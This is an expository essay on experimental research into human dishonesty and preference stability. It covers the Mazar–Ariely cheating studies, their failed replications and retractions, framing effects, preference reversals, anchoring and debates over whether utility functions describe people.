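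In the sixth experiment, 326 people answered 50 general-knowledge questions for ten cents per correct answer. Those whose work the experimenter checked got 32.6 right on average. The other groups copied their answers onto a sheet that already had the correct ones faintly marked, so they could fix their mistakes as they copied. One group handed in both sheets and claimed 36.2 correct answers, another shredded the original and claimed 35.9, and a third shredded both, took their own payment from a jar of money and claimed 36.1. Making cheating harder to detect did not increase it, even though a separate group of participants agreed that the risk of getting caught differed.

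### The Ten Commandments in 25 laboratories

The first experiment became one of the best known in the study of deception. A decade later, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated it with 5,786 students in 25 laboratories. They fixed their method and analysis in advance, and the three original researchers supplied materials and approved the protocol. The main analysis covers 4,674 participants at the 19 laboratories that met the inclusion criteria or had an exception approved in advance.

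Among people who could cheat, those who recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more matrices than those who recalled books (95% confidence interval: 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more). The original study found a drop of 1.45. The reduction, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within groups), was 0.48 in the original study and −0.04 in the replication. Results varied no more between laboratories than expected by chance, and the reminder did not work better where participants were more religious.

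One weakness of the replication is that there may have been little cheating to prevent. The students who recalled books claimed to have solved only 0.15 more matrices when they could cheat than when they had to hand in their work, and this difference could be due to chance. The original study found a gap of 1.16, but it compared the cheating group's own reports with scores that experimenters verified. When Verschuere and colleagues used that method on the data from all 25 laboratories, they found a gap of 0.56. Some of this may come from people who solved a matrix but didn't circle the numbers, or who mistakenly thought they had solved one.

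This problem may also affect the 2008 estimates of how much people cheat, but it cannot explain why the Commandments group claimed less than the books group, since both groups reported their own scores. Even by the original method, the replication does not show that the reminder reduced cheating, because the gap was larger after the Commandments (0.83) than after the books (0.56). The replication is therefore strong evidence against the original result, but weaker evidence about what reminders do when many people are cheating.

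The participants may also have differed. The first study took place at an elite university, and nobody recorded what other tasks its participants did beforehand. According to Medical Xpress (2018), the replication team also suggested that people now know more about dishonesty research. Any of these differences could matter, but if the effect depended heavily on who took part, it would probably have appeared in at least some of the laboratories.

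The original researchers also asked 75 students to predict the result. On average, the students predicted claims of 9.5 after the books and 7.8 after the Commandments, and this drop of 1.7 is slightly larger than the one in the experiment. The predicted drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and the researchers reported that the students did not expect the Commandments to reduce cheating significantly. They treated this as a sign that people misunderstand their own honesty, but predicting a drop that misses significance is not the same as predicting no effect.

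In 2024 the *Journal of Marketing Research*, which published the six experiments, attached an expression of concern about "the replicability of the results" to the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). An expression of concern warns readers about a paper without retracting it.

### Signing at the top of the form

If attention to morality matters when people are tempted, a signature at the top of a form should work better than one at the bottom, because by the time people reach the bottom they have already lied. In 2012 Mazar, Ariely and three colleagues reported this result from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants. People did the matrix task and then declared their earnings and travel expenses on a mock tax form. Those who signed a declaration of accuracy at the top claimed less than those who signed at the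 bottom. The effects on claimed matrix scores were 1.05 and 0.53 in Cohen's d, which is very large for a change in where people sign.

The third study used odometer readings reported by 13,488 car insurance customers. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 26,100 miles since their last report, compared with about 23,700 for those who signed at the bottom. People who drive less tend to pay less for insurance, so the researchers took the higher figure as a sign of honesty. BuzzFeed News reported that at least one insurance company adopted the idea and government agencies around the world tested it.

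Signing at the top then failed to reduce cheating in the laboratory. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 people. The first five used dice and word puzzles. The sixth, which all five members of the 2012 team joined, repeated the first 2012 experiment with 1,235 people. None found a significant effect, and the effect in the sixth was 0.04, compared with 1.05 in 2012. In the sixth study, 56% of the people who signed at the bottom cheated, so a lack of cheating is not a good explanation for the result. That study is therefore a better test of attention to standards than the Ten Commandments replication, at least if signing at the top really does draw attention to them.

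Kristal and colleagues also noticed a problem with the insurance data. Before anyone had signed, the cars in the bottom-signature group already had about 15,000 more miles than the cars in the other group. Random assignment of more than 13,000 customers would almost never produce such a gap. They published the data, and in 2021 Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, published evidence that someone had fabricated the data. An anonymous team had found most of that evidence. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted the 2012 paper the same year, and Retraction Watch reports that the retraction notice cited Data Colada's evidence.

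It is still not publicly known who fabricated the data. Ethier (2026) reports in *Data Colada Accuses Duke’s Dan Ariely Of Tampering With Data* that Ariely was the only author in direct contact with the insurer and that he denies fabricating anything. Ariely has said that a confidential inquiry at Duke University, where he works, found that he had not knowingly falsified data but should have vetted it more carefully. Duke has repeatedly declined to confirm or describe the findings, citing faculty privacy.

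In September 2026 *Psychological Science* retracted another of Ariely's papers, a 2002 study of deadlines written with Klaus Wertenbroch. According to the retraction notice, quoted by Retraction Watch, Data Colada's analyses "called into question the veracity of the overall findings". Ariely said that the data could not be trusted and that he was not sure how this had happened. Neither retraction covers the 2008 experiments. Problems in one dataset do not prove problems in another, but they make independent replication more important.

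The wider literature gives similar reason for caution. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš examined 286 statistical results from 99 articles and found signs that many would not replicate and that many unsuccessful studies had not been published. Of the 61 articles with more than one test result, 11 contained results that looked too good to be true. A single small experiment with a surprising result should therefore count for less here than its p-value suggests.

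### Does limited cheating need this theory?

The finding that most people cheat less than they could holds without the 2008 data. The pooled die-roll and coin-flip experiments show it, and so does the first study by Kristal and colleagues, in which people rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total. Honest reports would average 13, and the maximum was 24. People who signed first reported 14.8 on average, and the rest reported 14.5.

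Self-concept maintenance predicts limited cheating, but so does a stable lying cost that grows with the size of the lie. A reputation cost predicts it too, especially in the matrix task, where most people solve three or four matrices and someone who claims 20 is almost certainly lying. The reputation cost has the advantage of also explaining why people tell more partial lies when researchers cannot see the true number.

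The jar of money in the sixth experiment provides some evidence against a reputation cost, but it doesn't show that people were protecting their self-image. Nobody could trace what a person took, so reputation should not have mattered, yet the average stayed at 36.1. Mazar and colleagues knew only the total missing after each session, however. Everyone may have taken a little extra, or about a fifth of participants may have taken the full $5 while the rest were honest. A stable lying cost with no reputation cost predicts the second pattern. When the researchers could see individual claims, they found many people cheating a little, and it would be something of a coincidence if a completely different pattern had produced the same average at the jar.

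Another possibility is that people who overclaim by a few puzzles don't regard this as dishonest. Mazar and colleagues rejected this explanation because the Ten Commandments had made people stop, which they presumably would not have done if they saw nothing wrong with overclaiming. That argument is much weaker now that the replication has failed.

Limited cheating therefore cannot settle whether the cost of lying depends on the situation. Better evidence would be a change in cheating when the money, the risk and the audience stay the same. The experiments on the Ten Commandments and the position of a signature no longer provide such evidence, so only those on the honour code and the tokens remain. Kristal and colleagues explicitly make no claim about honour codes, because they compared two places to sign and did not set out to test whether signing helps at all. Later experiments on honesty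 oaths address that question more directly. But even if honour codes reduce cheating, signing one may change the act itself. Someone who signs and then cheats also breaks her word, and a person with stable preferences may mind that more than an ordinary lie.

The token result is harder to explain on the stable-cost view. The same second experimenter paid both groups, the final payments followed the same rule, and false claims were not obviously easier to detect in one group than in the other. If the result is right, people will lie for tokens that they immediately exchange for money when they would not lie for the money itself. Neither of the two replication projects tested this effect, which was large but comes from a paper whose best-known result failed to replicate.

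A failed reminder does not refute c(f) in general, because one can always reply that this reminder didn't change f in the way that matters. The formula rules out very little until someone specifies which situations raise the cost and which lower it. Mazar and her co-authors deserve credit for doing so in advance, with two mechanisms whose predictions could fail. To defend the attention mechanism now, a researcher would need to measure attention separately from cheating and show that cheating falls when attention rises.

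Even a reminder that worked would leave open what had changed. Suppose a woman's dislike of lying is fixed at $6, but she feels it only to the extent that she is thinking about her standards. Then

c(f) = a(f) × 6,

where a(f) is her level of attention, from 0 to 1. Distracted, with a(f) at 0.5, she lies for $5 because the lie costs her only $3. Fully attentive, she tells the truth. One could describe this as a lying cost that rises from $3 to $6, or as a stable value that she sometimes overlooks, and her choices would look the same either way.

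## The view that frames change beliefs and reasons, not values

Some psychologists and philosophers explain framing effects by arguing that the wording or setting of a choice can change what a person believes about it, or which considerations she acts on, while her values stay fixed. In the same way, a forecast can lead someone to take an umbrella by changing what she expects, while she dislikes getting wet as much as before. If the woman with the coin lies to avoid a deduction but not to earn a bonus, she may mind lying equally in both cases but interpret the two wordings differently.

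### What a speaker's wording reveals

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is, as with "half full" and "half empty". But a listener who hears that a glass is half empty learns both how much water it holds and that the speaker chose to describe it that way. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality* that this choice can be informative, because speakers don't pick their words at random. They call this information leakage. In their view, people should respond identically to two descriptions only if the speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision.

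In one of their experiments, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some dice had five black sides and one white side, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted some of the dice to make surprising results common. When each colour came up three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side said that it came up black three times out of six, compared with 36% of those whose die had five black sides. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

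A listener can run this in reverse with Bayes' rule. Suppose she hasn't seen the die and thinks the two kinds are equally likely. If she hears that three of the six rolls were black, the probability that black is the rare colour is

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) = 70%.

If she hears that three of the six were white, the probability is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or 21%. The two reports are logically equivalent, but she would be wrong to draw the same conclusion from both. Similarly, a doctor who mentions the 10 patients in 100 who die, rather than the 90 who live, may be hinting that the treatment is riskier than most.

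This shows that wording can carry information, but not that the information causes framing effects. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. Some participants read that a basketball player made 40% of his shots, while others read that he missed 60%. Those who read about shots made thought him more valuable. A new group read the same descriptions and guessed how well a typical player shoots, and their guesses were lower after "made" than after "missed". The researchers then gave these guesses to other people as background information, along with both of the player's percentages. These people valued him more highly if their guess came from someone who had read about shots made. They had never seen a one-sided description, so the inference about typical players was enough to produce the effect.

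People who can read such hints should also be more susceptible to them. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave participants a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Participants were more likely to say that boys are naturally better if they read "girls do just as well as boys", which hints that boys set the standard, than if they read the reverse. In two experiments with 1,593 people, those who were better at spotting this kind of hint in a separate test were more likely to answer in line with it. This is only a correlation, but it held when the researchers controlled for other social and reasoning skills.

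Under Tversky and Kahneman's standard, decision makers judge whether two descriptions are equivalent. McKenzie and colleagues put this question to people who had rated ground beef labelled "85% lean" and "15% fat". Of these participants, 45% had given the two labels different ratings. When the researchers showed the labels side by side and pointed out that only the wording differed, 15% of participants changed their answers. Those who had originally given different ratings thought, on average, that doing so was slightly reasonable, so at least some of them apparently don't see it as a mistake. Arguments for and against did little to change their minds.

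Information leakage is a less convincing explanation of Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the descriptions referred to lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain programme, but when the descriptions referred to deaths (400 for certain, or a two-thirds chance of 600), 78% chose the gamble. Each version describes both programmes in the same terms, so it is unclear why the wording would suggest that one is better. Sher and McKenzie found that 81% of people who preferred the certain programme described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But these people could choose the wording for each programme separately, and McKenzie and colleagues accept that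 leakage is not an established explanation of the original effect.

### Reasons that depend on the setting

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who would like an apple but declines because only one is left. If there were two, he would take one. Under the usual rules of consistent choice, adding a second apple should not change whether he prefers an apple to nothing. Sen called preferences like these menu-dependent. The guest's values stay the same, since he likes apples and dislikes being rude in both cases, but taking an apple is rude only if it is the last one.

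In another of Sen's examples, the options on offer change what a person believes. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed away if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She likes tea equally in both cases, but she would learn something about her host from the offer of cocaine. Neither example is a framing effect, because the available options change as well as their description. But both show that a choice can depend on its context even when the person's underlying values don't.

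The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List built a general theory of this kind, which they call reason-based choice. Every option has properties, and a person has a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. In a given context K, only some properties motivate her, and these form the set M(K). She prefers x to y in K if she ranks x's properties in M(K) above y's properties in M(K).

Context can therefore change the properties of an option, as when taking an apple becomes rude, or change which properties count as reasons, which allows for framing effects. Suppose the bonus wording makes the woman with the coin think about honesty and extra money, and she ranks an honest $5 above a dishonest $10. The deduction wording also makes her think about keeping what she already has, and she ranks a dishonest $10 with no loss above an honest $5 with a loss. Her ranking of these combinations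 of properties is the same under both wordings, but she lies only under the deduction wording.

Natalie Gold and List had earlier proposed a less flattering explanation in *Framing as Path Dependence* (2004). They model a person who considers one proposition at a time. She accepts those she is inclined to accept, unless the propositions she has already accepted imply an answer. She then accepts that answer, even against her inclination.

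In the disease problem, a person may be inclined to accept both that it isn't worth risking that nobody will be saved and that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death. The wording about lives saved brings the first principle to mind, which favours the certain programme. The wording about deaths brings up the second, which favours the gamble. She stops once she has an answer, so she may never notice that her principles conflict. Gold and List call such inclinations implicitly inconsistent. They prove that, in their model, the order in which someone considers claims can reverse her decision if and only if her inclinations are implicitly inconsistent about that decision. For a framing effect to occur, the two wordings must also lead her to consider claims in different orders, which only an experiment can show.

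The woman with the coin might likewise believe both that people shouldn't say false things for money and that they shouldn't have to hand back money they have been given. The bonus wording brings the first belief to mind, and the deduction wording the second. In Dietrich and List's theory, she has one coherent ranking, and the context determines which part of it applies. In Gold and List's, she cannot follow all her commitments at once. McKenzie and colleagues are more forgiving of such conflicts, arguing that neither choice is a mistake if her values don't settle which consideration should take priority.

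Researchers could also test Gold and List's explanation by having everyone answer the same questions about honesty and money, in the same order, before choosing. If they are right, the wording should then matter much less. Both theories are too flexible without independent evidence of what people are considering, because a theorist can always say the frame brought up whichever reason fits the choice.

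### What a setting tells people about lying

A setting can suggest that other people expect a false report, tolerate it or condemn it. Suppose the woman loses $2 whenever she lies, plus up to $5 for doing something that she thinks others condemn. If b(f) is the share of people she expects to condemn the lie in setting f, then

cost of lying = 2 + 5 × b(f).

Suppose lying costs her $2 plus $5 times the share of people she expects to condemn it. If she expects 80% to condemn it, lying costs her $6, so she tells the truth rather than lie for an extra $5. If she expects 40%, lying costs her $4, and she lies. The 2 and the 5 in the formula describe her values and never change. This formula is as flexible as one in which her attention varies, but researchers can ask her what she expects other people to think.

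In 2013 the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a way to do this. Participants read about a choice and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. They earn money if their rating matches the most common rating among other participants, which gives them a reason to report what they think others believe rather than their own opinion. Krupka and Weber applied the method to dividing money with a stranger. Participants judged it less appropriate to end up with everything by taking the stranger's half than by declining to share, though the final payments were the same. People who could take also kept less than people who could give.

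Good evidence shows that labels affect beliefs in games with two active players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate. *Investigating Dishonesty* (2021) recounts that people cooperate more when the experimenter calls the game the Community Game rather than the Wall Street Game. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found that this difference vanishes when the players move in turn, so that the second player sees what the first has done and doesn't need to guess. If the name changed how much people valued cooperating, it should still have affected the second player, so it probably worked by changing what players expected each other to do.

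A coin flip has no second player, so a label would have to work through beliefs about what is normal or acceptable. *Investigating Dishonesty* tested this online with 135 students in St. Gallen, Switzerland. Each student looked up a digit from 0 to 9, reported it and earned the reported number in Swiss francs. The digit was the second decimal place of a stock index for some students and came from a random number generator for the rest. Thinking about financial markets might make greed seem more acceptable. Students in both groups over-reported high digits, but the stock index made no significant difference (p = 0.90). A repeat in a laboratory, also with 135 students, found no difference either.

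Another 95 students guessed how often participants in the online experiment had reported each digit, and earned more for accurate guesses. They expected some dishonesty, and about the same amount in both versions (p = 0.88). *Investigating Dishonesty* cites Krupka and Weber's method for this task, but students were asked what other people do, not what those people consider appropriate. Students might have thought lying was more acceptable in the stock-market version without expecting more of it.

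The results fit the view that frames work through beliefs, since neither beliefs nor behaviour changed. They would also fit almost any other view, because a stock index may be too weak a reminder of greed. With fewer than 70 students in each version, the online experiment could reliably detect only a difference of more than a franc in the average report. The versions also differed in more than their associations, since students in the stock-index version could choose between a Swiss and a German index. They could have checked both and reported the higher digit.

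A better test would use a setting that does change beliefs. Abeler and colleagues changed participants' beliefs about how common high reports are by giving them suggested figures, but this did not clearly change what participants reported. People may still, however, lie more when they think others would approve of lying.

Even if beliefs and lying did change together, the beliefs might not be the cause. Cristina Bicchieri, Eugen Dimant and Silvia Sonderegger asked people for their beliefs about others before a die-roll task, when only some of them knew they would soon have a chance to lie. Those who knew were more inclined to believe that lying was widespread, apparently because this made their own lying easier to justify. Their beliefs about whether others approved of lying were not distorted in this way. Someone who has already decided to lie may therefore report a belief that excuses it,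 which a researcher could mistake for the reason they lied. Asking people who don't face the temptation, as in St. Gallen, avoids this problem but reveals only what people believe on average.

### When the wording carries no information

If a framing effect comes from what people infer from the wording, it should disappear once they know the wording carries no information. Experimenters usually assign wordings at random, but participants see only one and have no reason to think it was chosen at random.

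In *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, Leong (2020) tested this directly with the basketball player. Some of the 439 students read that a fellow recruiter had chosen whether to describe shots made or shots missed, and the rest read that a computer had chosen at random. Students preferred the player who "made 40%" to the one who "missed 60%" by about as much in both cases. In two further experiments, a friend read out the label on some ground beef, and a tear in the label hid either "lean" or "fat". If only one wording was visible, the friend's use of it should tell the listener less, but the framing effect again stayed about the same.

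Sher and McKenzie had anticipated such a result in earlier work. They suggested that people may draw inferences from wording automatically, just as a woman whose mouth turns up slightly because of a nerve disorder may look happy even to someone who knows about the disorder. But we would also expect this result if people infer nothing and "made" just sounds better than "missed". Leong asked these students only how valuable the player was, so we cannot tell from their answers which explanation is right.

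People did learn to ignore the wording in Leong's last experiment, a game played by 73 pairs of students. One student, the speaker, saw two cups of water and described one of them by how full or how empty it was. The other, the listener, saw neither cup and guessed whether the described cup was the fuller one. When both earned points for a correct guess, 78% of guesses were correct. When speakers instead earned points for wrong guesses, they stopped choosing their words according to which cup was fuller, and listeners stopped responding systematically to the words. However, this version always came second, after 16 rounds of practice, and listeners were guessing a fact rather than deciding how much they valued something.

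In a similar test of honesty, the experimenter would show the woman with the coin both the bonus and deduction wordings and tell her that hers had been chosen at random. Other people, with no opportunity to lie, would rate how acceptable a false report is under each wording. If the ratings were the same but people still lied more often to avoid the deduction, the information in the wording could not explain the difference. The remaining explanations would be the reasons the wording brought to mind, an automatic reaction to the words, loss aversion, or a lying cost that changes with the frame.

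## The view that there is no utility function to find

The explanations so far assume that people have values before anyone asks about them, even if the setting affects which values they act on. Many psychologists doubt this. Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and others argue that people often construct a preference at the moment of choice, using whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic illustrates this with an old joke about three baseball umpires, in which the first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. He thinks the evidence on preferences mostly supports the third umpire's view.

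On this view, the woman with the coin may have no lying cost until she has to decide whether to lie. A researcher who asks how much money it would take to make her lie would help create the answer.

The claim that preferences are constructed is mainly about complex or unfamiliar choices, such as gambles, jobs and surgery. Nobody has to construct a preference for $10 over $5. "Constructed" is also ambiguous. *Values and preferences* points out that it can mean simply that a preference changes with context, and in that sense all preferences are constructed. The stronger claim, that no ranking exists before the choice, is harder to show, because a person with fixed values may also choose differently in different contexts.

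### Choices that change with the wording

The most famous evidence is the disease problem, in which most people choose to save 200 of 600 people for certain rather than gamble, but choose the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave each version to a different group of about 150 students. The certain programme was 50 percentage points more popular when the wording was about lives saved. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they seen the other wording.

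The result replicates well. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect of about 0.6 in Cohen's d, roughly half the original. The interpretation of the result is less settled. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would mean the two versions aren't equivalent. When he wrote "exactly 200", the framing effect disappeared.

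If people understand the outcomes in the same way, the disease problem counts against any utility function defined only on outcomes, such as lives or money. But Tversky and Kahneman explained the choices without concluding that people have no stable values. In their prospect theory, a person values gains and losses relative to a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost matters a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people is therefore worth more than a third as much as saving 600, which favours the certain programme. Similarly, 400 deaths are more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble. The same value function produces both choices, and the wording changes only the reference point.

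Another of their experiments shows how far this can lead people from what they want. Participants made two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

73% of people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so each outcome is $10 better at the same odds. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined amounts, all of them chose the better combination. A version with real payoffs produced a pattern similar to the first group's.

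No utility function that depends on final payments and favours more money can explain the 73%. But the unanimous choice in the combined version suggests that people had a clear preference and failed to see how it applied, so this experiment is better evidence of a mistake than of missing preferences.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Preference reversals are a more direct challenge because they come from asking the same person about the same options in two ways. In 1968 Slovic and Lichtenstein noticed that people's choices between gambles depended mainly on the chances of winning, while the prices they put on gambles depended mainly on the amounts at stake. They predicted that a person could choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, and later tested this at a Las Vegas casino.

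One pair of bets there used chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers chose them about equally often but set a higher selling price on the long shot about 88% of the time.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that preference reversals had no bearing on economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed thirteen possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly around psychologists. They used real incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and controlled for the order of the questions and for the habit of asking a high price when bargaining, but the reversals persisted. Among people who chose the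 safer bet, 56% priced the long shot higher without incentives and 70% with them, though later researchers have questioned whether this measure shows that incentives made reversals more common. Grether and Plott wrote that the result seemed to suggest that "no optimization principles of any sort" lay behind even simple choices.

That view goes further than the evidence. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet but prices it at $2.50 and the long shot at $4. Her preferences may be circular, or her prices may not match her choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished these possibilities by also offering a fixed sum between the two prices, say $3. If she chooses the long shot over $3, and $3 over the safer bet, her choices are circular. If she chooses $3 over the long shot she priced at $4, she overpriced it relative to her own choices. Only 10% of reversals were circular. Nearly two-thirds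 came from overpricing the long shot alone.

Slovic's explanation is that a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar prizes. With non-monetary prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. A similar pattern appears outside gambling. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives.

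The circular choices are evidence against any utility function defined on the bets. The rest are evidence only against a single function that governs both choosing and pricing, so an economist could still fit a utility function to the choices alone. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) reach a similar conclusion using a model in which preferences vary randomly from moment to moment. They find that people are fairly regular within choice tasks and within pricing tasks, but seem to think differently in the two. Offering people $5 to lie may therefore not measure the same lying cost as asking them for the lowest sum they would lie for.

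It is also not obvious that people's choices reflect their preferences better than the prices they state. Someone who has always thought the long shot was worth $4 might think she made a mistake when she chose the safer bet.

### Arbitrary prices that change in a sensible way

If people have no settled value for something, an irrelevant number may supply one. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students some wine, chocolates, books and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each item at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. There was a chance they would have to buy an item at the price they accepted.

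Students whose random numbers were in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. The number shifted the prices students would pay, but almost all of them still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

The researchers then tested an experience with no market price. They played an unpleasant noise to 132 people and asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. On average, those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60 cents, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between them did not close over nine trials. A researcher who studied only one group could have drawn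 an orderly supply curve and concluded that it reflected a stable dislike of noise.

Ariely and colleagues propose that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a shopper would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine, and the first question mentions $25. She may say yes for no particular reason, but she then remembers her answer and makes later ones consistent with it, so she will certainly pay $25 for a better wine. An experiment supports this. People considered a different sum before pricing each of three noises, and the first sum influenced the last price more than the most recent sum did.

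A range of this kind means the shopper's preferences are incomplete. She prefers the wine to $5 and prefers $30 to the wine, but has no fixed ranking of the wine against the amounts in between. So she has some preferences, but too few to give every option a single number. The woman with the coin may likewise have no fixed preference about whether to lie for $5.

Much of this evidence counts only against a utility function that gives everything a definite money value. When 90 people ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the random number that had changed their prices did not affect the ranking. In another experiment, the anchor (the number people considered first) did not significantly change whether they preferred the noise or a painful squeeze of the finger, but an experiment with 44 participants could easily have missed an effect.

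The final experiment did not involve money. Fifty-nine people first considered whether they would rather drink a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade or hear the noise, for one minute in one group and three minutes in the other. Later, the one-minute group would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and the three-minute group would put up with 162 seconds. The arbitrary length of noise in the first question changed how people traded one unpleasant experience against another, which a utility function without money in it cannot explain either. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same researchers report that people sometimes don't know whether an experience they have sampled is good or bad.

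Ariely has had two other papers retracted, which is a reason to look closely at other researchers' replications of this one. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the first noise experiment and reported that it failed to replicate. The difference between the groups was 29%, about half the original, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.25). Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, object that the new data were too noisy to show whether the effect replicated. The estimated effect was a Cohen's d of 0.26, compared with 0.94 originally, but the data were compatible with anything from zero to 0.64. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them.

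Simonsohn repeats the social security experiment in his class every year and finds the anchoring effect. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka found it with real purchases. Other economists have found only very weak effects for ordinary goods, and when one team asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a visibly random price, the price had no effect in a large sample. Anchors probably move valuations in some settings, but the threefold differences in the original study are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

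### Does experience uncover preferences or create them?

Plott, who had failed to get rid of preference reversals in 1979, defended stable preferences in 1996 with his discovered preference hypothesis. He proposed that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question may be impulsive, but their choices become more systematic as they learn. If he is right, an experiment that asks 55 students about a keyboard once would show only the beginning of this learning.

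Some evidence supports him. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) studied reversals in markets. Slovic accepts that they and another team eliminated the reversals with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that Cox and Grether reduced them.

At a sports-card show, John List gave people one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If people kept whichever they liked better, about half should swap. In results published in 2003, nearly half of the professional dealers swapped, but fewer than a quarter of the ordinary visitors did. Dealers may always have been less attached to their possessions, but List later gave some people extra trading experience at random, and this also made them more willing to swap. In *Field Experiments on Anchoring of Economic Valuations*, List, Alevy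 and Landry also found that anchors influenced some consumers in unfamiliar situations but had no detectable effect on experienced traders.

However, people whose behaviour becomes more consistent may have learned to copy a market price rather than discovered a utility function. If they were discovering one, people who started with different anchors should end up with similar prices. Ariely and colleagues tested this by having groups of six to eight students bid for the chance to earn money by listening to the noise. Bids within each group became more alike over nine rounds, but groups that started with an arbitrary anchor of $1 did not converge with groups that started at 10 cents. The average payment for a noise was 59 cents in the $1 groups and 8 cents in the 10-cent groups.

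Nine rounds give people little practice at pricing the time they spend listening to a loud noise, and they have little reason to become good at it. Dealers at a card show have years of practice and lose money if they make mistakes. Plott's hypothesis is therefore most plausible for familiar choices with prompt feedback. Lying is familiar, but people rarely get feedback about how much honesty is worth to them. A person who lies for $5 may learn from feeling terrible afterwards, but may also excuse the lie and learn nothing.

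### A consistent agent beneath the errors

Ariely and colleagues say their results are hard to make sense of without distinguishing "revealed" from "true" preferences. Many behavioural economists draw this distinction. They treat a framing effect as an error and try to work out what the person would choose without it, perhaps with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this approach in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it pictures a human being as a perfectly consistent agent inside a faulty psychological shell. On this picture, removing the shell would reveal the agent's true preferences. But economists have offered no psychological account of where those preferences come from or why they should be consistent.

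A customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information and flawless reasoning, she may still feel a stronger desire for whatever is at the front, and acting on that desire is not a logical error. Correcting her mistakes would then leave her preferences as dependent on the display as before. The same could be true of the woman who lies to avoid a deduction but not to earn a bonus. An economist who wants to measure her true lying cost has to decide which of the two choices was a mistake, but the woman may not regard either as one.

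People do sometimes want to be consistent. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) that many participants said they wanted their decisions to obey standard axioms of choice. When shown that their choices between lotteries broke these axioms, many revised their choices. This is evidence against the idea that economists merely impose consistency on people from outside. But participants may have constructed a consistent ranking while revising their choices, rather than already having one. People can also be content with inconsistency, as most of those who rated "85% lean" and "15% fat" beef differently apparently were.

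Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's argument removes a reason for assuming that a hidden utility function exists, but it doesn't show that people lack stable preferences. That question has to be settled separately for each kind of choice. People ranked the keyboard above the trackball almost unanimously, which suggests that they have stable preferences for some choices.

### Decisions as a process

Kaj Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, makes a more practical argument. He accepts that a sufficiently complicated utility function could describe a person, as it could describe almost any behaviour, but he considers it the wrong tool for describing people because it leaves out why they want things, how their wants change, and what happens while they hesitate. In his view, utility functions suit the design of artificial agents that should be predictable and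 hard to exploit.

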